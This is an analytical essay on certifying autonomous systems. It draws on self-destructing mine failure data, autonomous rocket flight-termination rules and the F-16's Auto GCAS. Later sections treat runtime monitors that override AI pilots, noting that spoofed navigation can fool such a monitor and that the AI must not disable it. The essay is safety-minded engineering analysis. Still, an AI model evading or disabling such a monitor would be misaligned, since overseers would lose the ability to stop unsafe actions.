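The Pentagon told GAO that self-destruction works in 99.99 per cent of these mines and self-deactivation in more than 99.999 per cent. If the failures are independent, fewer than one mine in a billion would stay live, about a million times better than the protocol requires. The mine programme office also reported that tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years left no live mines. That record alone supports a failure rate below roughly one in 22,000 under proving-ground conditions.

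In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines. At the claimed failure rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. A contractor, Conventional Munitions Systems, later cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield and reported finding 1,977 that had failed.

CMS employed more than 500 people, including about 150 retired American military bomb-disposal specialists, and they recorded each type of item they destroyed. Kuwait paid the company for the area it cleared, so CMS had no obvious reason to inflate the number of items. The Pentagon's manager for mines visited the operation and judged its recording thorough and accurate.

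The Department of Defense objected to the figures. CMS had reported 746 duds of an artillery-fired anti-tank mine called RAAM, but American forces had recorded firing only 432 in the whole war. Defence officials thought this showed that the clearance teams had misidentified ordnance. GAO could not resolve the discrepancy, but replied that the department had offered no alternative data and had itself used the CMS figures in a study of clearance costs. Some of the department's experts suggested that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than they had recorded.

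The objection is serious, but removing every RAAM from the count still leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the number expected for the whole war. The Army's own 1998 field manual also gives a far higher failure rate than the official one. It puts the share of scatterable mines that fail to self-destruct at 2 to 5 per cent, or 2,360 to 5,900 of 118,000 mines. Later Army figures put the dud rate for RAAM at over 7 per cent with a short timer and over 10 per cent with a long one.

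Nobody knows how many mines fell in that sector, so the CMS count cannot be converted into a failure rate. If all 1,977 were genuine, they would make up 1.7 per cent of the mines that American forces reported using, well below the 10 per cent that the protocol later allowed. The true share could be higher, since other mines fell elsewhere in Kuwait and in Iraq. Mines can evidently meet the treaty's 30-day limit and still leave many duds.

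The count is also weak evidence about the batteries. CMS staff treated the mines as hazardous, and some believed they had seen Gators, an air-dropped type, explode without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war. They suspected that the desert heat had set the mines off. If they were right, a dead battery had disabled the mines' sensors without making the explosive safe.

The Air Force had dropped Gator mines without recording where, and some units drove into the minefields because they didn't know to wait for the mines to expire. Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that many officers had said privately that they would never use scatterable mines where their own troops operated, however short the timer.

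### The M85 in Lebanon

The best field measurements come from a related weapon, the Israeli M85 bomblet. It weighs about 300 grams, and one artillery shell scatters 49 of them. It should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a slow-burning fuse should set it off a few seconds later. Its makers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1 per cent would fail. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent.

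King, Dullum and Østern (2007) tested this in *M85* against what Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah left in southern Lebanon. King was a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, Dullum a Norwegian defence scientist and Østern an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines. Norway's government, which was promoting a treaty against cluster munitions, paid for the work.

Israel had not disclosed how many shells it fired or where, so the researchers counted the empty shell casings and base units at each site to estimate how many shells had opened over it, then multiplied by 49. Clearance teams searched the surface and the soil for duds. This produced usable dud rates for three sites.

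| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | at most 4 | 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The three Lebanese sites together had 42 duds from 392 bomblets, or nearly 11 per cent. In Norway's 2006 firing trials, 104 of 9,408 M85s failed, or 1.11 per cent. At that rate, the three sites would have had about four duds.

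The sample is small and biased, because clearance organisations reported only sites where they had found duds, which excluded any shell whose bomblets all exploded. Another clearance group estimated 1.5 to 3 per cent at a different site, though it had searched only part of the site and expected to find more duds. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel made M85s both with and without the self-destruct device, so King and colleagues photographed the duds to tell the two types apart. They also left out 43 duds from three shells that had opened too low or not at all, which kept their figures down. Sampling bias may have raised the average, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. If bomblets fail independently at the Norwegian rate, a single shell would leave six or more duds less than once in 50,000 firings.

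Before the war in Lebanon, the British campaign group Landmine Action accused UK officials, in *Out of Balance* (2005), of dismissing outside field data on cluster munitions as unproven while collecting none of their own. Norway's government was equally confident when it announced in 2004 a 1 per cent limit that would apply in any terrain or climate. It later suspended use of its own M85s.

The Norwegian trials also show how a large test can miss the mechanism that matters. They used more than 9,000 bomblets, but the self-destruct device had a chance to act in only 35. The bomblets fell on flat, hard gravel, which suits an impact fuse, so very few needed the device as a backup. Of the 104 duds, 95 had never fully armed, and the device cannot work until the bomblet has armed. In the other nine, the device failed. It worked in 26 of the 35 cases, or 74 per cent. Without it, the bomblets' failure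 rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11.

The backup fuse helped so little because it shares parts with the impact fuse. As the bomblet falls, a ribbon unscrews a pin and the spin throws a slide across, which arms the impact fuse and lights the slow-burning backup in the same movement. If a neighbouring bomblet dents the slot and the slide sticks, neither fuse can work. Both also fire the same detonator, so a faulty detonator disables both. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so both the impact fuse and the backup had failed.

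Some defenders of the M85 bomblet preferred a "hazardous dud rate", for which one published figure was 0.06 per cent. This rate treats unarmed duds as harmless. Norwegian researchers tested that assumption by tumbling unarmed duds in concrete mixers to imitate rough handling. Norwegian People's Aid reports that 19.4 per cent of the M85s exploded, so unarmed duds that looked safe could not be relied on to stay safe.

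### The law since the withdrawals

The Ottawa convention of 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. Five of its parties, all bordering Russia, have now left. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, but the convention does not provide for suspension, and a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends.

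The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. In 2022 the Biden administration limited American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. In December 2025 The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had rescinded those limits and ordered a new policy.

Amended Protocol II still binds the United States and the five states that left the Ottawa convention, so its limits of 10 per cent and one in 1,000 matter more to them than before. Its parties still meet annually, and UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, recorded plans for a conference in Geneva in November 2025. But the limits cover only anti-personnel mines. Scattered anti-vehicle mines have to self-destruct or self-neutralize, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible". In 2006 the coordinator of talks on stricter rules reported that states could not agree on how long such mines should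 stay active.

The exception for fenced areas may matter more along a defended border. Mines there need no timer or battery limit, because guards and fences keep civilians out and soldiers must clear the mines before abandoning the area. If an enemy attack drives the guards away, however, the protocol releases their side from these duties until it regains control. The mines then stay live without the guards who made a timer unnecessary. The enemy's forces must protect civilians from the mines as far as feasible. This is equivalent to a certifier approving a drone on condition that an operator watches it, without specifying what should happen if jamming cuts the operator's link.

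### Permission that runs out

The treaty figures reflect a useful design principle, that permission to act should expire unless someone renews it. A mine starts with a fixed period of permission, which runs out without any further signal. A drone's weapon could work the same way. Each valid message from the operator would allow it to fire for, say, ten more minutes, after which the firing circuit would disconnect. Jamming could then disarm the weapon but could not extend its permission to fire.

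The mine evidence suggests how to build this. The circuit could draw on a small store of charge that leaks away and that only an authenticated message can refill, so that expiry requires no action, just as a battery runs flat. The circuit should share as little as possible with the parts that aim and fire. Its clock should not rely on satellite signals, which an enemy can forge, and each renewal message needs a unique number so that an enemy cannot record and replay it. Any learned software on board should be unable to refill the charge on its own.

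Expiry disarms the weapon, but the drone still needs a route and somewhere to land. Unlike a minefield, which stays in place, a drone can also reach a larger area the longer its permission lasts. Flying at speed v for time t, it can reach any point within a distance vt, an area of π(vt)². At 60 kilometres an hour, half an hour of permission covers up to about 2,800 square kilometres, and doubling the time quadruples the area. A time limit on a moving weapon therefore needs a limit on area as well, and American policy on autonomous weapons also combines the two.

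Expiry also does not make the weapon better at choosing targets. If a drone's recognition software picks a wrong target an average of once every 50 hours of armed flight, cutting the permission from an hour to ten minutes reduces the expected number of mistakes per permission from 0.02 to about 0.003. The software is still as likely to err in the first minute as in the last. The operator must also renew shorter permissions more often, and may be unable to do so on a heavily jammed front. Commanders will then want longer permissions, and the certifier has to decide how long the weapon may keep choosing targets after the last message got through.

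## Rockets that destroy themselves without a ground command

Range safety is the practice of protecting people from rockets that go off course. A large rocket can carry hundreds of tonnes of propellant towards a town within a few minutes. The last resort is to blow it up while the wreckage can still fall on open sea or cleared ground. For decades an officer on the ground sent the radio command to do this. Some American rockets now carry a unit that sets off the explosive charges by itself. Although it becomes safe by exploding, such a rocket is like a scattered mine in that it has to reach its safe state without outside help.

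NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* describes the older method on the Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, a last layer of protection that worked only if a radio signal got through. Each booster had two antennas, two receivers that decoded the signal, and two detonators. When the officer sent the command, explosive charges cut the casing along 70 per cent of its length, which ended the booster's thrust.

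A failing rocket can become dangerous faster than a person can react (Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, 2021). SpaceX moved its Falcon 9 to an automatic system so that several boosters could fly back at once, and to support crewed launches. The company estimates that the system halves its range-related costs. Fear of jamming had little to do with the change to automatic systems.

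### From position to destruction

An autonomous flight safety system first has to determine the rocket's position, usually by combining satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which make up for each other's weaknesses. These sensors should be separate from the ones that steer the rocket. If both systems used the same wrong position data, the guidance system would steer the rocket off course while reporting normal flight, and the safety system would not detect the error. According to SpaceNews, the system that the manufacturer ATK first flew on a Minotaur 1 rocket from Virginia in November 2013 tracked the rocket without using the vehicle's instruments.

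The position data then go to redundant computers. On the Falcon 9, these computers sit in separate housings, each with more than one sensor input. The core software came from NASA, the Air Force and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency). SpaceX added a layer to adapt it to its rocket.

The computers compare the rocket's position, speed and attitude with rules that engineers load before launch. *Autonomous Flight Safety System (AFSS)* (2007) describes an earlier NASA project in which the local range safety authorities set these rules, choosing from types that human officers already used. Under a typical rule, the computers might calculate where the wreckage would land if the engines stopped now, and destroy the rocket if that point crosses a line on the map. An engineer can calculate the right answer for any position and speed in advance and check that the software gives it.

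The designers must also decide how many computers have to agree to destroy the rocket. On the Falcon 9, either chassis can do so alone. Suppose each chassis fails to fire when it should with probability q, fires when it shouldn't with probability f, and errs independently of the others. For small q and f, the choices compare as follows.

| Rule for firing | Chance of failing to fire | Chance of firing wrongly |
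|---|---|---|
| Either of two | q² | about 2f |
| Both of two | about 2q | f² |
| Any two of three | about 3q² | about 3f² |

The either-of-two rule puts public safety ahead of saving the rocket. But the Falcon 9 system must also tolerate any single fault without setting off the charges by accident, so each chassis needs its own safeguards against false alarms.

Finally, the charges open the propellant tanks or split the motor casings. The thrust stops, and the pieces fall along a path that analysts modelled beforehand.

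### When the navigation data disappear

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches under Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Safety Requirements* requires the flight safety system to abort a flight if the tracking data become invalid and further flight could break a safety limit. A short gap in the data therefore need not end a launch.

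One way to apply the rule is to calculate before launch how long the rocket can safely fly without position data from each point in its flight. Suppose the last good position puts the predicted impact point 30 kilometres from a safety limit, and the worst possible turn would move it towards the limit at 1.5 kilometres a second. The impact point could reach the limit in 20 seconds. If the charges take two seconds to act, the unit can wait 18 seconds for the data to return, and must fire them if it hasn't.

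A drone that loses its position can no longer find its way home. The rocket can still reach its safe state without navigation because it needs only a clock and a working firing circuit. Part 450 also protects the firing circuit by requiring an abort, while the safety system still works, if the rocket approaches conditions that could disable that system and further flight might break a limit.

Sometimes, though, destroying the rocket is the wrong response. Under Part 450, operators must set the limits so that an abort does not put more people at risk than letting the rocket continue. Late in a flight, the duty to abort can end if the rocket can still complete a useful mission and destroying it would no longer make much difference to the risk of a serious accident. If there is a crew on board, destroying the rocket endangers them. Range staff can work out these exceptions before launch, so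 the unit does not have to evaluate them in flight.

### How much risk a licence allows

The main limit in Part 450 is on *expected casualties*, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure if repeated many times. For the public, excluding people in aircraft and staff at neighbouring launch sites, this average may not exceed one casualty per 10,000 launches. The chance of harm to any one member of the public may not exceed one in a million.

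Imagine a rocket that goes astray on 5 per cent of its launches and would then cause 0.1 casualties on average. Without a flight safety system, it would cause 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 casualties per launch, 50 times the limit. A system that works 99.9 per cent of the time changes the sum. If d is the average number of casualties from the debris of a successful abort, the launch is acceptable when

0.05 × (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × d) ≤ 0.0001

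Therefore, d has to stay below about 0.002. In this example, debris from successful aborts uses up almost the entire allowance, and failures of the safety system account for about a twentieth of it. Choosing where to destroy the rocket matters more than making the charges even more likely to fire.

The limit applies to each launch, so total risk grows with traffic. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that the FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035. If each posed the maximum risk allowed, together they would cause about one casualty a year.

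Average casualties can be low even when a rare failure would be disastrous, so Part 450 also uses the number of casualties expected if a given failure occurred. This number, called the *conditional expected casualties*, determines what kind of safety system an operator who relies on flight abort must use.

| Conditional expected casualties from a foreseeable failure | Flight safety system |
|---|---|
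| More than 0.01 | Highly reliable: 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence |
| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | One that meets the general rules for safety-critical equipment |
| 0.001 or less | Not needed to guard against high-consequence accidents |

The figure of 0.999 appears in the current text and applies separately to the equipment on board and to any equipment on the ground. If both parts of a human-commanded system only just met it, the whole system would work about 99.8 per cent of the time (0.999 × 0.999). Without the ground part, only the on-board equipment's allowance for failure remains.

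Even these fairly precise rules have caused confusion. Part 450 requires operators to set limits that keep conditional expected casualties from off-course failures at or below 0.01. Some applicants thought they had to calculate this separately for aborted and unaborted flights, while others counted only one of the two. In November 2026 the FAA proposed a single averaged figure, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). The weighting will matter a lot, because an average can hide a rare, severe outcome behind a common, mild one.

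Another of the November proposals would let operators switch the abort capability off for one phase of a flight and back on for a later one. This makes sense where an abort would protect nobody, but it adds a mode change that has to work every time. If The Register's account of the Fire Scout is right, that drone failed at this kind of change. Neither proposal is in force, and the FAA is taking comments until 9 December.

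### The military standard

The military test ranges have their own rulebook, the Range Safety Group's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319). The ranges use "flight termination system" to mean the equipment that ends a flight, whether an officer or a computer triggers it. The Range Safety Group's members include the missile range at White Sands, the Space Force's launch units in California and Florida, NASA, and the naval air centre at Patuxent River, where the Fire Scout began its flight.

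The civil and military rules overlap in practice. In the FAA's *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report*, an advisory committee asked for clearer procedures for using the ranges' documents to meet the agency's reliability requirement.

Vandenberg, the Space Force's launch base in California, publishes a roadmap for certifying autonomous systems. The base's *Flight Termination System* also lists test cases for the *mission data load*, the file of rules and limits for a flight. That file should be tested separately because even perfectly reliable hardware will destroy a healthy rocket if someone enters a boundary incorrectly. The same list includes a template for a safety staff console display, so the ranges apparently still want people to monitor flights.

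### Why nobody runs 2,995 trials

The calculation is the same as for the mines. To show a reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence with no failures allowed, a tester needs the smallest n for which

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the test requires 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the required total rises to about 4,740. Each complete trial destroys a rocket, so no operator will run even a small fraction of that many.

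Part 450 therefore requires a *design* reliability of 0.999, supported by suitable analysis and testing. An older part of the launch rules described the analysis in more detail (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Operators had to build a statistical model of the system's reliability that included the results of two searches. One was for single parts whose failure would disable the system, and the other, called sneak circuit analysis, was for unintended electrical paths that could fire the charges or stop them from firing.

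Redundancy reduces the number of tests required to a practical level. Suppose two identical channels can each destroy the rocket. If each works 97 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both fail in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of cases, which meets the target. A tester can show 97 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence with 99 failure-free trials of a channel. Most of those trials can be run on a bench, using heat and vibration to simulate flight.

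As with the mines, the saving depends on the channels being independent. If two channels run the same software and a rule is wrong, both will make the same mistake, and bench tests of the hardware will not reveal it. For safety-critical software, Part 450 requires testing by a team independent of the developers, and nobody may approve their own work.

Shadow operation adds evidence from real flights. The system receives live data and calculates its decisions but cannot carry them out. SpaceX flew its unit this way on 13 Falcon 9 launches, while the existing system remained in control. This is weak evidence of reliability, because 13 trials without a failure show only that reliability is at least about 79 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

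On a launch that stays on course, a shadow unit should do nothing, but so would a unit with no power, so the correct decision doesn't show that the unit works. Its telemetry does show whether it tracked the rocket through real vibration, kept its satellite fixes, and came close to a false alarm. Engineers could learn more by giving the unit artificially tight limits that a normal flight would cross, which would also test the decision to destroy. The charges would still need separate tests.

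### Starship's late destruction

The automatic unit first flew as the Falcon 9's primary safety system on 19 February 2017. In a paper from early 2021, Prokop and colleagues report that every Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy launch since that flight had used it. SpaceX also fitted an autonomous system to Starship, its much larger rocket, which first flew as a complete vehicle on 20 April 2023 from Boca Chica, Texas.

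On that flight, leaking propellant caught fire at the base of the booster. The fire eventually cut the connection to the main flight computer, according to a SpaceX statement quoted in Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight*. Most of the engines stopped receiving commands, and the rocket went out of control. It lost altitude and began to tumble, and the safety system issued a destruct command. All the detonators fired as expected, according to SpaceX's account in Aerospace News, but the rocket did not break up at once. Elon Musk said the delay was nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023).

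The safety unit sent the destruct signal even though the rocket's own control system had failed, which is why the two are kept separate. The charges went off but did too little damage, so the system completed every electrical step without making the rocket safe. An object moving at 500 metres a second travels 30 kilometres in a minute, enough to cross a limit that analysts had set by assuming a prompt break-up.

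Reliability is easy to measure at the wrong point in this sequence. Part 450 requires operators to allow for the delay between the breach of an abort rule and the safety system's expected activation, but Starship's delay came after activation. A reliability figure that counts detonation as success would therefore have missed the fault. An analyst should still have considered a slow break-up, because other parts of the regulation cover the hazards of a malfunctioning vehicle and the physics of its debris.

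The FAA (2023) closed its investigation that September and listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous safety system. SpaceX said it had upgraded the system. Uneventful launches could not have exposed the problem because the charges were never needed to break up a vehicle, just as the M85's backup fuse was seldom needed in the Norwegian trials.

### What a weapon could borrow

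The rocket's separate safety unit should adapt well to drones. A drone could carry a small computer with its own sensors and power supply, whose only function is to disconnect the firing circuit when the drone might leave its approved area. As with the rocket, an engineer could check the unit's rules before each mission. The time limit on flying without position data could also apply to drones. Suppose a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour loses all its position data five kilometres inside the boundary, and its missile has a range of two kilometres. The missile could reach past the boundary after three minutes, so the unit would have to disarm it by then. An enemy who jams the navigation can shorten the time the drone is armed but cannot make the missile reach beyond the approved area, though one who spoofs the navigation with false positions might.

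Self-destruction is harder to justify for a drone than for a rocket, because the drone's owners want it back and it may be flying over people. The operator usually loses little by blowing up an errant rocket, since the mission has already failed, but a drone that can't determine its position because of jamming may be undamaged.

Object recognition is even harder to certify this way, because engineers lack a full description of a military truck and so cannot work out the right answer in advance, as they can for a line on a map. Splitting the problem into independent parts doesn't help much either. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures will probably fail on the same unusual truck, so a developer cannot simply multiply their error rates and needs something closer to the 2,995 trials. Shadow operation, which compares the software's choice with the operator's, could supply many trials cheaply.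 But the operator may also be wrong, and trials at home don't include an enemy trying to fool the camera.

In two space projects that Prokop and colleagues describe, engineers had to narrow a visual task greatly to gain confidence in it. NASA's Orion spacecraft can navigate by photographing the Earth or the Moon if it loses communications. The software for this has to measure a large, well-known globe and is only 8,800 lines long. The team still ran more than 21,000 pass-or-fail tests, using thousands of synthetic images, many of them deliberately abnormal.

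The other project was a camera system that helped NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers land in 2004. It compared photographs of the ground to estimate how fast the wind was carrying the lander sideways. The chance of a wrong estimate had to be below 0.1 per cent, but the system was allowed to give no estimate up to 10 per cent of the time, because the landing might succeed without one. A weapon could similarly have a strict limit on how often it attacks the wrong target and a much looser one on how often it holds fire. This would suit the patrol drone better than a weapon defending a convoy. The software would also have to detect when its identification of a target is uncertain, which is difficult with learned classifiers.

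On a launch range, unlike a battlefield, staff also know the place and time of the flight, clear the danger area and load the rules themselves. Part 450 lists the causes that a flight hazard analysis must consider, such as component faults, software, weather, human factors and deficient procedures, but does not mention an attacker. Removing the ground command leaves an enemy no order to block or forge, but the satellite signal, the software and the mission data are still exposed. The figure of 0.999 describes how often the equipment should work when it meets ordinary faults. A military authority could not apply it to a jammed or captured system without a new argument about what the enemy can do.

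## A collision-avoidance system that can overrule an AI pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and hands it back to the pilot, whereas a rocket's safety unit can only end the flight. Engineers built Auto GCAS for human pilots who have fainted or lost track of where the ground is. But its calculation doesn't depend on who is flying, so a similar system could also overrule trained software.

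### Waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS combines satellite positioning with digital terrain maps, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began immediately, and compares that path with the ground. According to the U.S. Air Force, the recovery starts when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The system rolls the aircraft upright and then pulls up at a nominal 5 g, or five times the force of normal gravity.

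Fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose, so a system that took over at a fixed height would keep interrupting them. Auto GCAS waits until there is almost no room left to recover, so it acts mostly when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it if it still gets in the way.

Fighter Sweep, an aviation site, describes a student pilot's F-16 that was heading for the ground from about 17,000 feet. Auto GCAS started the recovery at 8,760 feet, when the aircraft was flying at 652 knots (about 335 metres a second). Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery, which is shorter than many blackouts.

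Development testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. If the pull-ups count as independent trials, they support a failure rate below about one in 560. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014, and more than 600 carried it by 2016. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

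The latest official count, from the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. A Lockheed Martin executive gave a higher figure, at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

The laboratory also attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to working aircraft flying into the ground, and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. Together, these figures imply about 74 per cent fewer deaths. The count of saves can't confirm this, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. It is still good evidence that the recovery works in service, in situations no test pilot had arranged.

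### Watching a controller that nobody can verify

Auto GCAS is a *runtime monitor*, a simpler component that monitors a complex controller during operation and takes over before the system crosses a safety limit. Even if engineers cannot verify the complex controller, be it a tired human or a neural network, they can verify the monitor and the recovery manoeuvre if they keep both simple enough.

The civil standard for this arrangement is ASTM International's F3269. Bloomfield and Rushby cite its 2017 edition, which covers uncrewed aircraft, as an industry guideline that endorses guarding AI with conventionally engineered components. A 2021 revision calls the technique *run-time assurance*.

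The method can be stated precisely. Let x be the aircraft's state, meaning its position, velocity and attitude. Let A be the set of acceptable states, here those above the ground and within the aircraft's structural limits. Write B(t, x) for the state t seconds after a recovery begins from x. The safe set is

S = {x : B(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0}

An aircraft can be in A without being in S. For example, an aircraft in a steep dive 50 metres above the ground hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't pull up in time to avoid crashing.

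The monitor checks the state every Δ seconds. Write C(t, x) for the state after the complex controller has stayed in charge for t more seconds. The switching condition is then:

- Keep the complex controller if C(t, x) is in S for every t from 0 to Δ.
- Otherwise, start the recovery now.

An aircraft that starts in S stays safe whatever the controller does. Either it will still be in S at the next check, or the monitor starts a recovery while it is still in S, where recovery works by definition. Since nobody can predict exactly what a neural network will command, the check should allow for the worst that the aircraft could physically do in Δ seconds. The monitor therefore needs a model of the aircraft but not of the AI. Sensors are also imperfect, so the check has to pass for every state that fits their readings.

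Bloomfield and Rushby call regions of operation like S *viability domains*, and recommend them because they let engineers reason about safety without understanding everything the system does. The condition "every t ≥ 0" is too strong for an aircraft, which will eventually run out of fuel. In practice, engineers check the recovery until the aircraft reaches a steady climb and leave the rest of the flight to whoever takes over next.

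### How much height a recovery needs

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second with its wings level, and half a second passes between the decision to recover and the start of the pull-up. The aircraft is descending at 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres a second, so it loses 50 metres of altitude before the pull-up starts.

It then follows an arc until it is flying level. Of the 5 g, about 1 g only holds the aircraft up, which leaves 4 g to bend its path. The radius of the arc is

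r = v² / 4g = 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,019 metres

and the height lost along it is r × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres. The recovery therefore needs about 187 metres in all. Using a constant 4 g errs slightly on the safe side, because gravity opposes the turn less while the nose is down. A fuller calculation at constant speed gives 134 metres for the arc.

The height lost in the arc grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft in the same dive at 300 metres a second loses about 382 metres. An upside-down aircraft must first roll upright, and at 200 metres a second it loses at least another 100 metres for each second it spends rolling.

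The monitor compares a measured position with a map, and errors in either can use up the margin:

| Error | Height lost from the margin |
|---|---|
| The map puts the ground 20 metres too low | 20 m |
| The measured altitude is 15 metres too high | 15 m |
| The position is 100 metres out, over ground that slopes at 20 degrees | 36 m |
| All three together | 71 m |

A monitor that made no allowance for these errors would start the recovery at a calculated height of 187 metres when the aircraft was really at 116, and the aircraft would hit the ground. With an allowance of 71 metres, the monitor would start the recovery at a calculated height of 258 metres. But if the measurements were right, it would take over unnecessarily from a pilot who planned to pull up at a safe height of 230 metres. A larger allowance gives more protection but causes more nuisance takeovers.

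Jamming makes this worse because the position error grows with time. With the constant inertial error used earlier for a drone, the position is about 180 metres out after ten minutes without satellite signals and 720 metres after 20. On the same slope, those errors amount to about 66 and 262 metres of height, and the second is more than the whole recovery needs. The monitor could widen its allowance as the drift grows, but this would push the aircraft higher, where enemy radar can find it more easily. Under spoofing, the monitor might not detect that it needs a wider allowance. A radar altimeter can show that the ground directly below doesn't match the map, but it doesn't measure the ridge ahead.

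### The X-62A dogfights

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force's test pilot school uses to try out experimental flight software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, a DARPA programme had it flown by learned agents, which are programs that had practised air combat by trial and error in simulators. In September 2023 the agents flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, which DARPA announced in April 2024. The teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

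VISTA keeps the ordinary F-16 flight controls as a backup and can return to them when an experiment exceeds preset limits. Safety pilots on board could also switch the agents off, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres before they allowed attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles an hour.

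If 1,200 miles an hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered those 2,000 feet in little more than a second. A safety pilot who first noticed a problem at that distance would have had almost no time to react, so safety must have depended largely on the automatic limits, the rules of the exercise and the other pilot.

The 21 flights showed that learned agents can fly a real fighter close to another aircraft without the crew having to step in. They can't establish a failure rate because they did not repeatedly test one fixed system. Software changes averaged nearly 5,000 lines per flight. DARPA also did not announce which side won. The opponent was cooperating on safety, which an enemy would not do, and people on board could switch off the agents without a radio link. The results are therefore weak evidence about an uncrewed aircraft whose link is jammed.

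The U.S. Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to accompany crewed fighters. Two prototypes first flew in 2025, and in February 2026 the Air Force announced that the programme had entered a new phase of testing that includes weapons integration. Most public information is about milestones like these. The Air Force has disclosed much less about the limits on what the software will be able to do in combat or the failure rate it must meet.

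Military rules for certifying such software also lagged behind those for civil aircraft in 2023, according to Capdevila Llompart's master's thesis, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (2023). She tests civil guidance on a camera system for air-to-air refuelling and proposes a NATO standard. Refuelling is a fairly easy test because the tanker and the receiving aircraft cooperate. She also lists evasive manoeuvres and target identification among the functions that military rules must cover. In both of those, an opponent works against the system.

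### The case for certifying the monitor

The X-62A's software changed far too often for anyone to recertify the whole aircraft each time. If the monitor and the recovery stay fixed while the AI changes, evidence about them can accumulate, and retraining the AI need not void their certificate. This works only if the AI cannot alter or disable the monitor. A human F-16 pilot can override the collision-avoidance system, but software that replaces the pilot should not be able to.

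Suppose the AI puts the aircraft on course for the ground once in 100 flight hours, and the monitor fails on at most one in 10,000 of those occasions. The aircraft would then crash in this way at most once in a million flight hours. Showing that the AI alone is this safe would take about three million flight hours without a crash.

The monitor needs far less testing, because engineers can also examine its design. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and the tester knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is about even. If the tester was already 95 per cent confident, from examining the design, that it contains no faults, the system will probably run for another 10n hours without a failure. Nobody can currently examine a large neural network well enough to be that confident before testing.

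The calculation for the monitored aircraft depends on the monitor's failure rate in situations the AI creates, which may differ from its rate in tests. If a false position steers the AI towards a hillside and also gives the monitor the wrong distance to it, the monitor is most likely to fail when it is needed. The monitor should have its own position source where possible, for the same reason that a rocket's safety unit does.

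### Dangers the monitor cannot measure

Trustworthy sensing is the hardest requirement to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if its guards are verified and use no AI, even to perceive their surroundings. An aircraft confined to a block of airspace qualifies because ordinary navigation equipment can detect when it is leaving. Auto GCAS, which relies on a terrain map, also qualifies, but the map doesn't show other aircraft or a person standing where a drone is about to land.

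Their example of how learned perception can fail is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and radar classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the laser scanner's classification switched between "vehicle" and "other", then to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same information would have had the same problem, even if its own code were correct.

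Bloomfield and Rushby respond by proposing three layers. A primary AI does the driving or flying. A second layer, which may also use AI, monitors for danger and steers away early. The third layer backs up both with a conventional guard that has crude but verified responses, such as emergency braking. The second layer only has to make emergencies rarer, so modest confidence in it is enough. The claim that the whole system is safe depends on the guard.

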